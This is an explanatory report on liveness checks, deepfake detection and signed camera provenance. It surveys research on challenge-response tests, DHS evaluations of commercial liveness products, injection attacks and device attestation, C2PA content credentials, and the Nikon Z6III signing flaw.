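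More magnification makes the blur stronger, but this helped only up to a point, because fakes from DeepFaceLive and another tool, RemakerAI, began to blur as well. Accuracy was 84% at 2.5 times magnification and 83% at three times. The vibration has to be strong enough for the camera to record but too weak for the face-swapping software to detect, and better software could detect any vibration the camera records.

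### Following a moving light

*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, July 2026) proposes testing two reactions of the eye together. A dot moves unpredictably across the screen while its brightness changes at random. The caller's gaze should follow the dot after about 150 milliseconds. The pupil should react to the brightness after about 290 milliseconds, a reaction few people can control.

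The score rewards a gaze that follows the path and a pupil that follows the light, then subtracts a penalty if either reaction comes too early or too late:

S = w₁G + w₂P − w₃Φ

G is the best correlation between the gaze and the path of the dot. P is the best correlation between the measured size of the pupil and the size predicted from the light. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1, and w₃ is 2. The penalty is

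Φ = (τg − 150)² / 2σg² + (τp − 290)² / 2σp²

where τg and τp are the measured delays of gaze and pupil in milliseconds, and σg and σp describe how much each delay normally varies. The caller passes if S reaches a threshold, which Kably has yet to set.

In Kably's main comparison, σg is 20 and σp is 30. With these values, a perfect match with typical delays scores 2. If a face swap adds 50 milliseconds to both delays, Φ is about 4.5 and the score falls to −7, even if the movements match perfectly.

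Honest people could lose points the same way. Kably cites a normal range of 230 to 357 milliseconds for pupil delays. Someone at the slow end would lose about 5 points, more than the 2 points available for a perfect match. A larger σp would reduce this penalty but would also let slower fakes through.

Nobody has yet tried the test on people. Kably simulated 10,000 attempts for each kind of caller, drawing the human delays from ranges in medical studies. This table gives the AUC for telling a live fake from a genuine caller:

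| Delay added by the fake | One round | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| 10 ms | 0.541 | 0.643 |
| 25 ms | 0.717 | 0.966 |
| 50 ms | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| 75 ms | 0.997 | 1.000 |

Repeating the test helps only if there is a delay to detect. It helps less if an impostor's computer is fast in every round, as Kably acknowledges, and the same should apply to an honest person whose eyes are always slow. The simulation did very well against old recordings (0.996) and mechanical eyes (1.000), but largely because of its assumptions. For example, Kably modelled mechanical eyes by simply cutting the pupil correlation to a fifth.

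An alternative is to use people's natural gaze. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, propose comparing where a caller seems to look with what is on the caller's screen. They argue that people's gaze in conversation follows patterns that current fakes don't reproduce. This would be less intrusive than a moving dot, though the verifier would no longer choose the challenge.

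### Lamps, glasses and bad connections

Room light dilutes the signal from a screen. If a room puts nine times as much light on a face as the screen does, switching the screen off darkens the face by only a tenth. Guo and colleagues found that a desk lamp of up to 460 lumens made little difference to corneal reflections, but they had shut out daylight. In the trials by Tang and colleagues, darkness was a worse problem than sunlight, which was a minor one as long as it didn't shine straight into the camera.

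Changing light, such as a television's, may be harder for a screen-light test to handle than a steady lamp. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) gives indirect evidence. It describes FaceTell, a system that uses reflections on people's faces to work out what else they are doing on their computers during a call. A second changing light source made FaceTell less accurate, and so did a skin-smoothing filter. Both would presumably weaken an honest caller's response to a screen-light test too. The test may also pose a privacy risk, since video detailed enough for it may reveal what else is on the caller's screen.

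Glasses add another reflecting surface in front of the eye, which could hide the cornea or show a second copy of the pattern. Guo and colleagues list obstructions as a limitation, but neither they nor Tang and colleagues give separate results for people who wear glasses. Until somebody does, treating a missing corneal reflection as proof of a fake would be unwise.

Compression removes fine detail that these tests need. Guo and colleagues could recover shapes from the cornea but hardly any colour, and suspected that Zoom's compression was the cause. The vibration test may suffer more, because it depends on tiny differences in sharpness. Xie and Luo suggest running the analysis on the caller's phone when the connection is poor. That preserves the detail, but the verifier then has to trust a phone that may belong to the impostor.

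Network delay causes a similar problem for timing. Internet delays vary by far more than two milliseconds, so a distant verifier can't apply the limit from *Face Flashing* without trusting a clock at the caller's end. A correlation test can allow for a slow connection by shifting the response in time until it best fits the challenge, but this also helps a face swap that takes a while to draw each frame.

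### Better light and faster rendering

These methods test whether the face shows the right light or blur (physical consistency) and whether it does so soon enough (response time). Screen-light correlation and the vibration test rely mainly on physical consistency. *Face Flashing* and the ocular test also rely heavily on response time.

The evidence for consistency checks is mostly old and comes from tools that were not designed to pass them. The two tools from 2022 drew eyes with no trace of the pattern. By 2024, two of the five tools that Xie and Luo tried could partly reproduce strong blur. When an impostor uses a live swap, a real camera records the correct light and blur on his face, so the swap only has to preserve them. Its colour matching might carry over a slow change in brightness, but a shape reflected in the cornea should be harder to preserve. Tang, Guo and Xie and their colleagues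 did not test a generator built to relight a face correctly, so their results don't show how large the checks' remaining advantage is.

(A related method, *Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025), puts a hidden code into the light of a whole scene to protect recordings of it.)

Response time still distinguishes some real callers from fakes. In the Brno sessions run by Firc and colleagues, attacks took about a second longer. In Kably's simulation, a gap of only 50 to 75 milliseconds is enough to tell them apart, or about 25 with repeated rounds. An ordinary webcam takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so Kably specifies a fast infrared sensor.

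Faster rendering shrinks this gap, and the simulated test is no better than chance when the gap is zero. Tang and colleagues' objection to gestures also seems to apply to eyes. Human reactions take time, and a fast enough computer can use that time to prepare an answer. Reflected light leaves the computer almost no time, but only a verifier with trusted equipment can measure the difference.

### What a correct response proves

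If the light, blur and timing are all correct, the verifier has good evidence that a physical object with a face-like surface is in front of the camera, provided that the equipment can be trusted and no generator can imitate the response. This doesn't establish who or even what the object is. Kably admits that a living person could watch the dot for the impostor and pass, unless the verifier also checks the pattern of the iris. Tang and colleagues set aside disguises and identical twins, and accepted that a silicone mask might pass. They suggested that skin and silicone might differ in how they reflect each colour, but left that test for later.

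They also dismissed robots with human faces as infeasible to build. Eight years later, Chen and Xu tested six deepfake detectors and three liveness models on footage of a robot face that moves its lips in time with speech. They set each system to reject 5% of genuine faces in a standard collection. The robot videos had been compressed several times, so Chen and Xu put videos of real people through similar processing for comparison.

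The table gives the share of frames each system flagged. The main footage shows the robot speaking three sentences in 39 short clips, and the direct recording is one ten-second video of the same robot.

| System | Real people, processed | Robot, main footage | Robot, direct recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake detectors* | | | |
| Effort | 10.9% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| SRM | 11.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
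| F3Net | 14.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Xception | 10.3% | 46.7% | 95.9% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 11.0% | 6.4% | 0% |
| SBI | 6.7% | 4.4% | 99.1% |
| *Liveness models* | | | |
| MiniFASNet | 14.1% | 100% | 100% |
| AENet | 4.9% | 98.2% | 0% |
| MN3 | 5.5% | 18.3% | 0% |

Three deepfake detectors flagged nearly every frame of the main footage, but two others, EfficientNet-B4 and SBI, flagged under 7% of frames, a lower rate than for real people. The liveness models disagreed just as much. MiniFASNet flagged every frame but also rejected about one in seven frames of real people, and its wide view included the robot's neck and cables.

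Even the detectors that flagged the robot probably did so for the wrong reason. Chen and Xu compared videos of the real robot with computer-generated videos of it speaking the same sentences. When they hid everything except the face, three of the six deepfake detectors gave the real robot higher fake scores than the generated one, although a detector of generated pixels should do the opposite. They conclude that current systems react to a face that doesn't look human. The reaction was also easily disrupted, since moderate JPEG compression cut the share of frames Effort flagged from 99.9% to 33.2%.

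The study can't show whether a lifelike robot would fool these systems, because Chen and Xu didn't build an impostor or copy a real person, and all the physical footage shows the same unconvincing robot. They warn against reading the results as evidence that robots are easy to catch.

Chen and Xu predict that a lifelike robot would pass gesture challenges, though this is untested. The prediction also applies to the vibration test, because a shaking camera blurs a silicone cheek just as it blurs a real one. The ocular test might be harder to pass, because the robot's pupils would have to react to light at a human pace. The only evidence for this so far is Kably's assumption that mechanical pupils would do it badly.

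## Liveness checks in remote identity verification

Banks and government agencies use liveness checks when people open accounts or claim benefits online. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the selfie shows a living person who matches the document. Vendors sell these checks as finished products, so test laboratories can compare them on hundreds of volunteers. Most trials of gestures or screen light had far fewer participants.

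### From document to decision

1. **Document.** The applicant photographs a driving licence or other identity card. Software judges whether the card is genuine and copies the portrait from it.
2. **Selfie.** The applicant takes a picture or a short video of their face, usually in the service's app or on its website.
3. **Liveness.** Software decides whether a living person was in front of the camera.
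4. **Face match.** Another program compares the selfie with the portrait.
5. **Decision.** The service accepts the applicant, rejects them, asks them to try again or passes the case to a human reviewer.

Sometimes the liveness check is the only step that can stop an impostor. A stolen identity card will pass the document check because it is genuine, and a good mask of its owner may pass the face match.

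Vendors usually call a liveness check "active" if the applicant has to do something, such as turn their head, and "passive" if the software just analyses the picture. The international standard uses three different categories and does not define "active", according to slides by CITeR (2025), a US centre for research on identification technology. The categories are checks without a challenge, checks that need a voluntary response (such as blinking on request) and checks that provoke an involuntary one (such as a pupil reacting to light).

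Each step also wrongly rejects some genuine applicants. Suppose the document check rejects 3% of them, the liveness check 5% and the face match 1%. If the errors are independent, about 91% of genuine applicants pass all three steps (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99).

Most real combinations do much worse. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, liveness and face-matching products in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), by the contractor SAIC, reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users and that fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. Arun Vemury, director of the DHS biometrics centre, said only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote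 selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The median is closer to the result of picking products at random than to what a careful buyer would get.

DHS followed this with a new round of tests in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that face matching was the strongest step, with 10 of 16 products meeting every threshold. Document checks were the weakest. One of the better products accepted 13.79% of fake documents and rejected 0.6% of genuine ones, while another accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones.

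### The RIVR liveness results

The liveness part of RIVR covered six active and twelve passive products. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes a test with 645 volunteers and three phone models. The attacks came in three classes. Class A covered printouts and screens, class B masks and cut-out photos, and class C fakes that needed special hardware or more money. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

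Eight of the twelve passive products met the threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine users wrongly rejected, but only one met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks wrongly accepted. Of the six active products, two met the BPCER threshold and three met the APCER threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only two of the 18 products, one active and one passive, met every threshold.

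DHS published the results under aliases, but some vendors have identified themselves. These three had the most notable results:

| Product | Track | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (A2) | Active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (A5) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision (P9) | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

Paravision's product looks best overall. It made fewer errors of both kinds than Idemia's, and Paravision says the next-best passive product had an APCER of roughly 14%, about eight times its own. The company also claims its product is ten times faster than the best active product, but that comparison is unfair because the active times cover the whole transaction, including the volunteer's part, while the passive times cover only the analysis of an existing picture.

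The active label is misleading too. In its announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), Identy.io describes its check as entirely passive, with no gestures. It competed in the active track because volunteers there went through the vendor's full capture process. Since this passive check had the best security score in the active track, RIVR's results can't show whether challenges improve security.

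Identy.io exceeded the 5% BPCER threshold only on iPhones, where it rejected 6% of genuine users, compared with 3.4% on Android. Its APCER of 0% is impressive but doesn't prove that no mask can fool it. If a product stops all of 300 attacks, its true error rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 1%.

More expensive attacks are not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that a passive product from Aware, another vendor, blocked every class C attack. The product still missed the APCER threshold, so simpler fakes must have got through.

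The earlier RIVTD round was stricter in some respects, with benchmarks of under 3% for both errors. Idemia's 2025 result would have missed both benchmarks, while Paravision's would have met them. None of the six active products met the BPCER benchmark in RIVTD. Their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Idemia's product stopped every attack in that round but missed 3.3% of attacks in RIVR. The attacks may have improved, or Idemia may have made its product more lenient to reject fewer genuine users.

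### Ten thousand applicants

These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are attackers using physical fakes, which leaves 9,900 genuine applicants. With Idemia's error rates:

Attackers admitted = 100 × 0.033 ≈ 3

Genuine people rejected = 9,900 × 0.048 ≈ 475

The service stops 97 attackers but turns away almost five genuine people for each one. The same calculation for all three products gives:

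| Product | Attackers admitted | Genuine people rejected | Genuine share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | 0 | 594 | 86% |
| Idemia | 3 | 475 | 83% |
| Paravision | 2 | Under 50 | About a third |

A rejection is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless the product rarely rejects genuine users. Most services would let these people try again, so not all 475 are lost customers, but attackers can try again too. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a mask that works will keep using it.

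A laboratory certificate gives a buyer less information than this. The ISO standard for testing liveness checks sets no pass mark, so laboratories choose their own. iBeta, a widely used US laboratory, requires an APCER of 0% but often allows a BPCER of up to 15%, according to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*. At 15%, a certified product could reject 1,485 of the 9,900 genuine applicants. Identy.io and Paravision both report perfect scores on iBeta's second level, but both made errors in RIVR.

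### Who gets rejected

Rejection rates also depend on the lighting, the phone and whether anyone helps. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive products on photographs of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set the products to reject about 1% of genuine users. Here, a product passed if it rejected fewer than 3% on each of three phones:

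| How the volunteers took the picture | Products that passed | Rejection rate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff helping | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Similar brightness, with only an app guiding them | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff helping | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from a statistical model of all the results. One product rejected almost nobody in office lighting but 66% of people photographed in low light with an iPhone. The study included no attacks, but Howard and colleagues warn that rejections like these put pressure on a service to loosen its settings. It would then miss more attacks, even in good light.

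Error rates differed most clearly by age. In RIVTD, active checks wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The gap appeared in 10 of the 12 combinations of active product and phone type. Differences by gender, race or skin tone were inconsistent. Paravision says some active products in RIVR also made more errors with older users.

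Passive checks showed fewer differences, perhaps partly because of how DHS tested them. Staff supervised the photographs for the passive checks in RIVTD, while volunteers used the active products themselves. If older people had more trouble following instructions or aiming the phone, the passive test would not have shown it.

A complete identity verification service can treat groups differently even if its liveness check doesn't. A US General Services Administration study tested five commercial services on 3,991 people. Two performed equitably and two did worse for certain groups, according to the Digital Government Hub's summary.

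NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow performance for any demographic group to be at most 25% worse than for all users combined. NIST illustrates the rule with face-matching errors. If a service applied it to liveness error rates of 9% for users under 46 and 20% for users 46 or over, it would fail unless almost two thirds of its users were in the older group.

### The gap in a mask test

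All of these scores come from tests with physical fakes, in which testers held a printout or screen up to a phone's camera or wore a mask in front of it. A liveness product can look for the glare of a screen, the texture of paper or the edge of a mask.

Injection bypasses the camera, so there may be no glare, paper or edge to find. A 0% APCER is therefore compatible with any success rate for injection, including 100%. Identy.io, the vendor with the 0% score, acknowledges that checking images after capture is no longer enough and that the capture process itself needs protection. (It sells that protection too.)

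A random gesture wouldn't close the gap either, since the injected face swaps in the Brno sessions copied the impostor's own movements.

*PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026), an advertisement for a research post at NIST, warns that injected media can deceive the people who review applications and defeat face matching and liveness checks. DHS holds immigration interviews and some identity checks by video. In 2024 it complained that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and similar platforms let a caller substitute a virtual camera (software that mimics a webcam) without the other participants noticing. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* reports that the department wanted software that would warn users if the security of a call changed.

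### Standards for injected video

CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, covers how to test products against injection attacks. It separates the false material, such as a generated video, from the method of getting it into the data stream. A laboratory tries combinations of the two and records which ones the product blocks or detects. The ISO/IEC 25456 project is meant to produce an international standard on the same subject.

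An injection test is more like a computer security test than like a test with masks. Masks vary from one attempt to the next, so an error rate is a sensible summary. But if a tester finds a way to replace the camera stream, that method may work every time until the vendor fixes the flaw. The result therefore depends a lot on the testers' skill and time, and can go out of date when the app or the phone's operating system changes.

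US rules now cover both kinds of attack. For physical fakes, NIST requires remote checks to keep IAPAR below 7%. IAPAR is the share of attacks that get through the whole system as the person they imitate, so a mask counts as a success only if it passes both the liveness check and the face match. A product with an APCER of 3.3% would meet the limit against the same attacks. One with an APCER of 14% might also meet it, if the face match stopped more than half of the fakes that passed the liveness check.

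NIST also requires independent tests of the software under conditions similar to actual use, and publication of at least a summary of the results. The face match must accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and reject no more than one genuine user in 100. Rejected applicants must have a way to complain.

The latest revision of the guidelines adds controls for injection attacks and forged media, according to NIST's list of changes. Kantara, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. iProov (2025), a liveness vendor, recommends that buyers ask for CEN/TS 18099 results and proof that a product checks the sensor and the device. The advice is self-interested but reasonable, since a vendor could otherwise present a test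 against masks as proof of protection against deepfakes.

In September 2026, DHS extended RIVR testing to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The plans include sharing deepfake data.

An injection test measures whether outside pictures can get into the data stream, however realistic they are. A test on deepfakes may measure only whether software recognises generated pictures, and its results may become outdated as generators improve.

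### How a phone vouches for its software

One defence against injection is device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves that nobody has tampered with it. Many phones have a protected chip, or a protected area of the main processor, that holds a private key and won't release it. A typical exchange works like this:

1. **Request.** The service sends a fresh random number to its app on the applicant's phone.
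2. **Report.** The phone's protected hardware or operating system describes the state of the phone, such as whether it started with the manufacturer's software and whether the app is the original version.
3. **Signature.** The protected hardware signs the report together with the random number. (On some phones, the manufacturer's server does part of the checking and signs the result.)
4. **Check.** The service verifies the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks for revocation. It then decides whether a phone in that state is acceptable.

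In the cryptographic form of challenge-response, the prover is the phone's chip instead of the applicant's face. The chip signs a random number, which rules out replay. Better face generators don't make this check easier to pass, because a convincing face doesn't help produce the signature.

Attestation usually gives only indirect evidence that the pictures came from the camera. It shows that the operating system and app are intact, and the service infers that an intact phone passes on what its camera captured. This inference fails if an attacker uses a flaw to change the camera's data without changing the attestation report. It also fails if someone extracts a key from one phone and uses it to sign reports for other phones, at least until the manufacturer revokes the key. A camera that signed its own pictures would give more direct evidence.

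Apple's Face ID combines a trusted device with a physical challenge, though it unlocks a phone rather than proving identity to a remote service. According to Apple's 2017 security guide, quoted by CITeR, the camera takes flat images and depth maps in a random order and projects a random pattern specific to the device. The phone controls the projector, the camera and the check, so an attacker has no easy place to insert a video. Face ID also avoids the remote timing problem that limited *Face Flashing*, since everything happens inside one device.

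Attestation also excludes some honest applicants. An old phone may lack the necessary hardware, and some people replace their phone's operating system for reasons unrelated to fraud. If a service rejects all of these applicants, its rejection rate for honest applicants is higher than the BPCER of its liveness check.

### Use and fraud

Government use in the United States is substantial. The Department of Labor offers identity verification to states for unemployment benefits. Twenty-five states that had signed a data-sharing agreement by June 2024 had until the end of September 2026 to join its enhanced service, and some other states were already using it. These figures don't show how many selfie checks were done. The vendor Identy.io claims over a billion identity transactions worldwide, but its count includes other kinds of biometric check.

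There is no good official count of how often criminals beat selfie checks. A service can count the attacks it catches, but a successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer until someone reports a loss. Even then, investigators may not know whether the impostor used a mask, an injected video or a real person's help. A US House subcommittee discussed identity verification and benefit fraud in July 2026. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026) warns that the government often can't keep up with fraudsters who break into online systems, but that warning covers much more than selfie checks.

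Vendors often speak about injection with more confidence. Identy.io calls it fast-growing and easy to carry out at scale, but gives no figure. It may well be right, since one injected video can be used against many services, while a mask has to be in front of a camera each time. But a vendor mostly sees attacks on its own customers, and it can also detect more attacks because its detection has improved or it has more customers.

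### Challenge or trusted device?

The main protection in a selfie check seems to be moving from what applicants do to the equipment that records them. The methods work against different attacks, and this table is a rough guide to what each adds:

| Attack | Random gesture | Passive liveness software | Device attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo in front of the camera | Stops it | Usually stops it | No help |
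| Impostor wearing a mask | Little help | Good products usually stop it | No help |
| Injected old video | Usually stops it | Unreliable | Stops it if the device is intact |
| Injected live face swap | Helps only if the swap distorts | Unreliable | Stops it if the device is intact |

A challenge no longer seems essential for detecting physical fakes. Paravision's product had the lowest APCER (the share of attacks accepted as genuine) of the passive products, which ask the user for no action, and Identy.io's stopped every attack without asking for gestures. The service still needs liveness software, though, because a phone that hasn't been tampered with issues a valid attestation even when its camera is pointed at a mask.

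The trusted device provides most of the protection against injection attacks. A gesture can rule out an old recording, but so can a fresh signed report from the phone. The gesture still adds protection if an attacker gets past the attestation, though how much depends on whether the attacker's face swap can render it. RIVR's published results don't measure how often attestation fails, so the case for attestation rests on how it works, not on a comparable error rate.

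Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, moved in the same direction in September 2026 by adding mobile driving licences, which applicants keep on their phones. Kimery's *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (2026) describes this as part of a wider expansion of cryptographic, biometric and device-based defences. A licence signed by the issuing state removes the need to judge a photograph of a plastic card, which was the weakest step in RIVR.

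Many people apply on a laptop, where a website usually can't get comparable proof about the webcam. A service can send them to a phone to take the selfie, or it can accept the webcam and rely more on liveness software and human reviewers. If it accepts the webcam, an attacker can avoid the stronger protection on phones by applying on a laptop.

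## Cameras that attach signed provenance records

The kind of protected chip used to verify a phone's software can also sign the phone's photographs. When a picture is taken, nobody knows who will later want to check it, so there is no live exchange in which a checker sends the camera a random number. A separate timestamp is therefore needed to show when the camera signed the picture.

The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a scheme from the BBC and Microsoft. The signed record attached to a picture is called a manifest, though companies usually present it to the public as "Content Credentials".

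### From shutter to signed file

1. **Processing.** The camera turns the sensor's raw data into a finished picture. It adjusts colour, reduces noise and usually compresses the result to a JPEG. A phone may also merge several exposures.
2. **Hashing.** Software calculates a hash of the file, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. **Manifest.** Software writes a list of assertions about the picture, such as the camera model and whether AI played any part. One of the assertions contains the hash.
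4. **Signature.** The camera uses its private key to sign a summary of the assertions, called the claim. It attaches a certificate for the matching public key.
5. **Timestamp.** A timestamp authority signs the camera's signature together with the current time. (C2PA makes this step optional.)
6. **Embedding.** The camera stores the manifest inside the image file. Editing software that supports C2PA can later add a manifest of its own.

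Three short formulas summarise steps 2, 4 and 5:

h = Hash(F − X)

s = Sign(C)

t = Timestamp(s)

F is the file, X is any part of it that the hash skips, and C is the claim, which depends on h. If someone alters a pixel, h no longer matches. If they replace h to match the altered file, C changes and the signature s fails. The hash has to skip part of the file because the manifest sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. But these formulas don't protect X, and C doesn't include t, and researchers later found problems with both omissions.

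### What the validator checks

A validator is a program, often on a website or in a photo app, that examines the manifest. Each check establishes something different:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone who controlled the private key signed exactly this claim | Whose key it is |
| Certificate chain | An authority that the validator trusts certified the key | Whether someone has since stolen or misused the key |
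| Timestamp | The signature existed by the stated time | How long before that the camera took the picture |
| Revocation (optional) | The authority had not withdrawn the certificate | Misuse that nobody has reported |
| Hashes | The protected parts of the file match what the camera signed | Anything in the unprotected parts |

The certificates are the same type that websites use to prove their identity (C2PA, 2025). Since version 2.0 of the specification (January 2024), validators have had an official trust list of the authorities whose certificates they should accept.

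If a photograph of a flooded street passes every check, the viewer has good evidence that a key certified for a certain make of camera signed it by a certain date. But the street could be a film set, or the caption could name the wrong town. The certificate may not identify the photographer either, since it often belongs to a device or an app.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a declarative system, meaning it records what the signer declares, whether true or not. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded, such as an edit made in a program that doesn't support the standard.

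The C2PA technical specification includes a principle that the standard should only show that provenance data belongs with the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. It should not include a judgment about whether the data is good or bad.

### How the Pixel 10 protects its keys

Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, brought signing to a mass-market camera. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Google's own account of the design, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that the Pixel Camera app attaches a manifest to every JPEG it takes.

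A security chip called Titan M2 generates and stores the signing key. Google's certificate authority certifies the key only after attestation shows that the phone, its copy of Android and the app are genuine, and that the chip itself created the key. The attestation also shows how recently the phone received security updates.

Each key signs only one photograph. If a phone used the same key for all its pictures, anyone could match an anonymous photograph with one that the owner had posted under their real name. Lynch and Hanna say that the certificate authority doesn't require a user account and doesn't log IP addresses or other information that could link a certificate to a person. However, if someone compromises a phone, the lack of a link between its certificates could make it harder to find and revoke them all.

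The Pixel can also add a timestamp without an internet connection. It keeps a protected clock, separate from the one the user can set, and synchronises it whenever the phone is online. The clock keeps working offline as long as the phone stays switched on. After a certificate expires, the trusted timestamp gives the validator evidence that the phone signed while the certificate was still valid.

The Pixel Camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. Lynch and Hanna say that only Android can currently support this rating for a mobile app. They acknowledge that the arrangement depends on an intact operating system and app, both of which need regular security updates.

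The design looks strong, but it requires a lot of trust in Google, which makes the phone and the app, issues the certificates, maintains the clock and sits on C2PA's steering committee. A valid Pixel manifest would therefore do little to reassure someone who distrusts the company.

### Cameras for professionals

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures in October 2023. The larger manufacturers have concentrated on news photographers, who have more reason than most photographers to prove where a picture came from.

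Canon's signing cameras are the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. Canon began rolling it out in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* goes further by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, which is meant to catch a photograph of a screen. As of December 2026, this check covers still pictures but not video. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers with compatible Alpha and Cinema Line cameras can now share this proof too.

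The Z6III was Nikon's first camera to support a similar service. Nikon (2025) said the signed record would let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. The company released the feature on 27 August 2025, but about a week later this claim no longer held.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, a photographer, had used one of the camera's existing features to make it sign a picture it had not taken. He first did this with a picture from a camera that had no certificate. A few weeks later, he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

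The cryptography was unbroken, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out. The camera's key correctly signed the data it received, but the camera's software should not have submitted that data for signing. A validator could not have detected a problem with the pug from the signature alone, and the camera would have signed a more believable fake in the same way.

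Nikon quickly suspended the service. Nikon Rumors published its notice in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (5 September 2025). The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon's online manual describes the same weakness in ordinary revocations, where a camera that stays offline continues to display a revoked certificate as valid.

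Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on Monday 22 September, says that Nikon emailed users late the previous week, apparently on 18 or 19 September, to say it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. By the time the article appeared, Horshack's pictures already failed validation when he forced the software to check for revocation, so Nikon had revoked at least his certificate.

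Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, instead date the revocation to November 2025, probably by mistake. Their summary, dated 23 April 2026, describes a validator accepting the pug "over six months later", which fits a revocation in September but not in November. Nikon may have revoked other certificates later, but the pug's certificate was already invalid in September.

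Revocation invalidated the proof attached to honest early users' pictures, because Nikon couldn't tell which signatures were genuine. The fakes still passed validation on many websites, since the available tools did not check for revocation by default. Nikon couldn't fix that by itself. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

The practical harm was probably small. heise's *Photo news* argues that few people were using signed photographs, so few fakes are likely to have circulated. The column suggests that C2PA's members test one another's new firmware for this kind of gap, even if that delays a launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reports that Nikon's service was still disabled in late August 2026, almost a year after the suspension.

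### An independent security analysis

The most thorough criticism of C2PA comes from Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They published a short summary for policymakers in April 2026 alongside a longer study, *Security Analysis of C2PA and its Implementation*, which they revised in June. One co-author works for the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, has evaluated C2PA since 2021 and runs an online service for detecting altered photographs, so he has some professional interest in a different approach.

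Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the first version of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers describe mathematically what each party sends and receives, then use software to search for ways an attacker could leave honest parties with different beliefs.

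The team judged C2PA against five goals. The specification claims only the first two:

1. A validator can detect tampering with the manifest.
2. A validator can detect changes to the protected parts of the file.
3. The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp.
4. Validators with the same version and trust lists agree about a manifest.
5. A validator can detect a change anywhere in the file.

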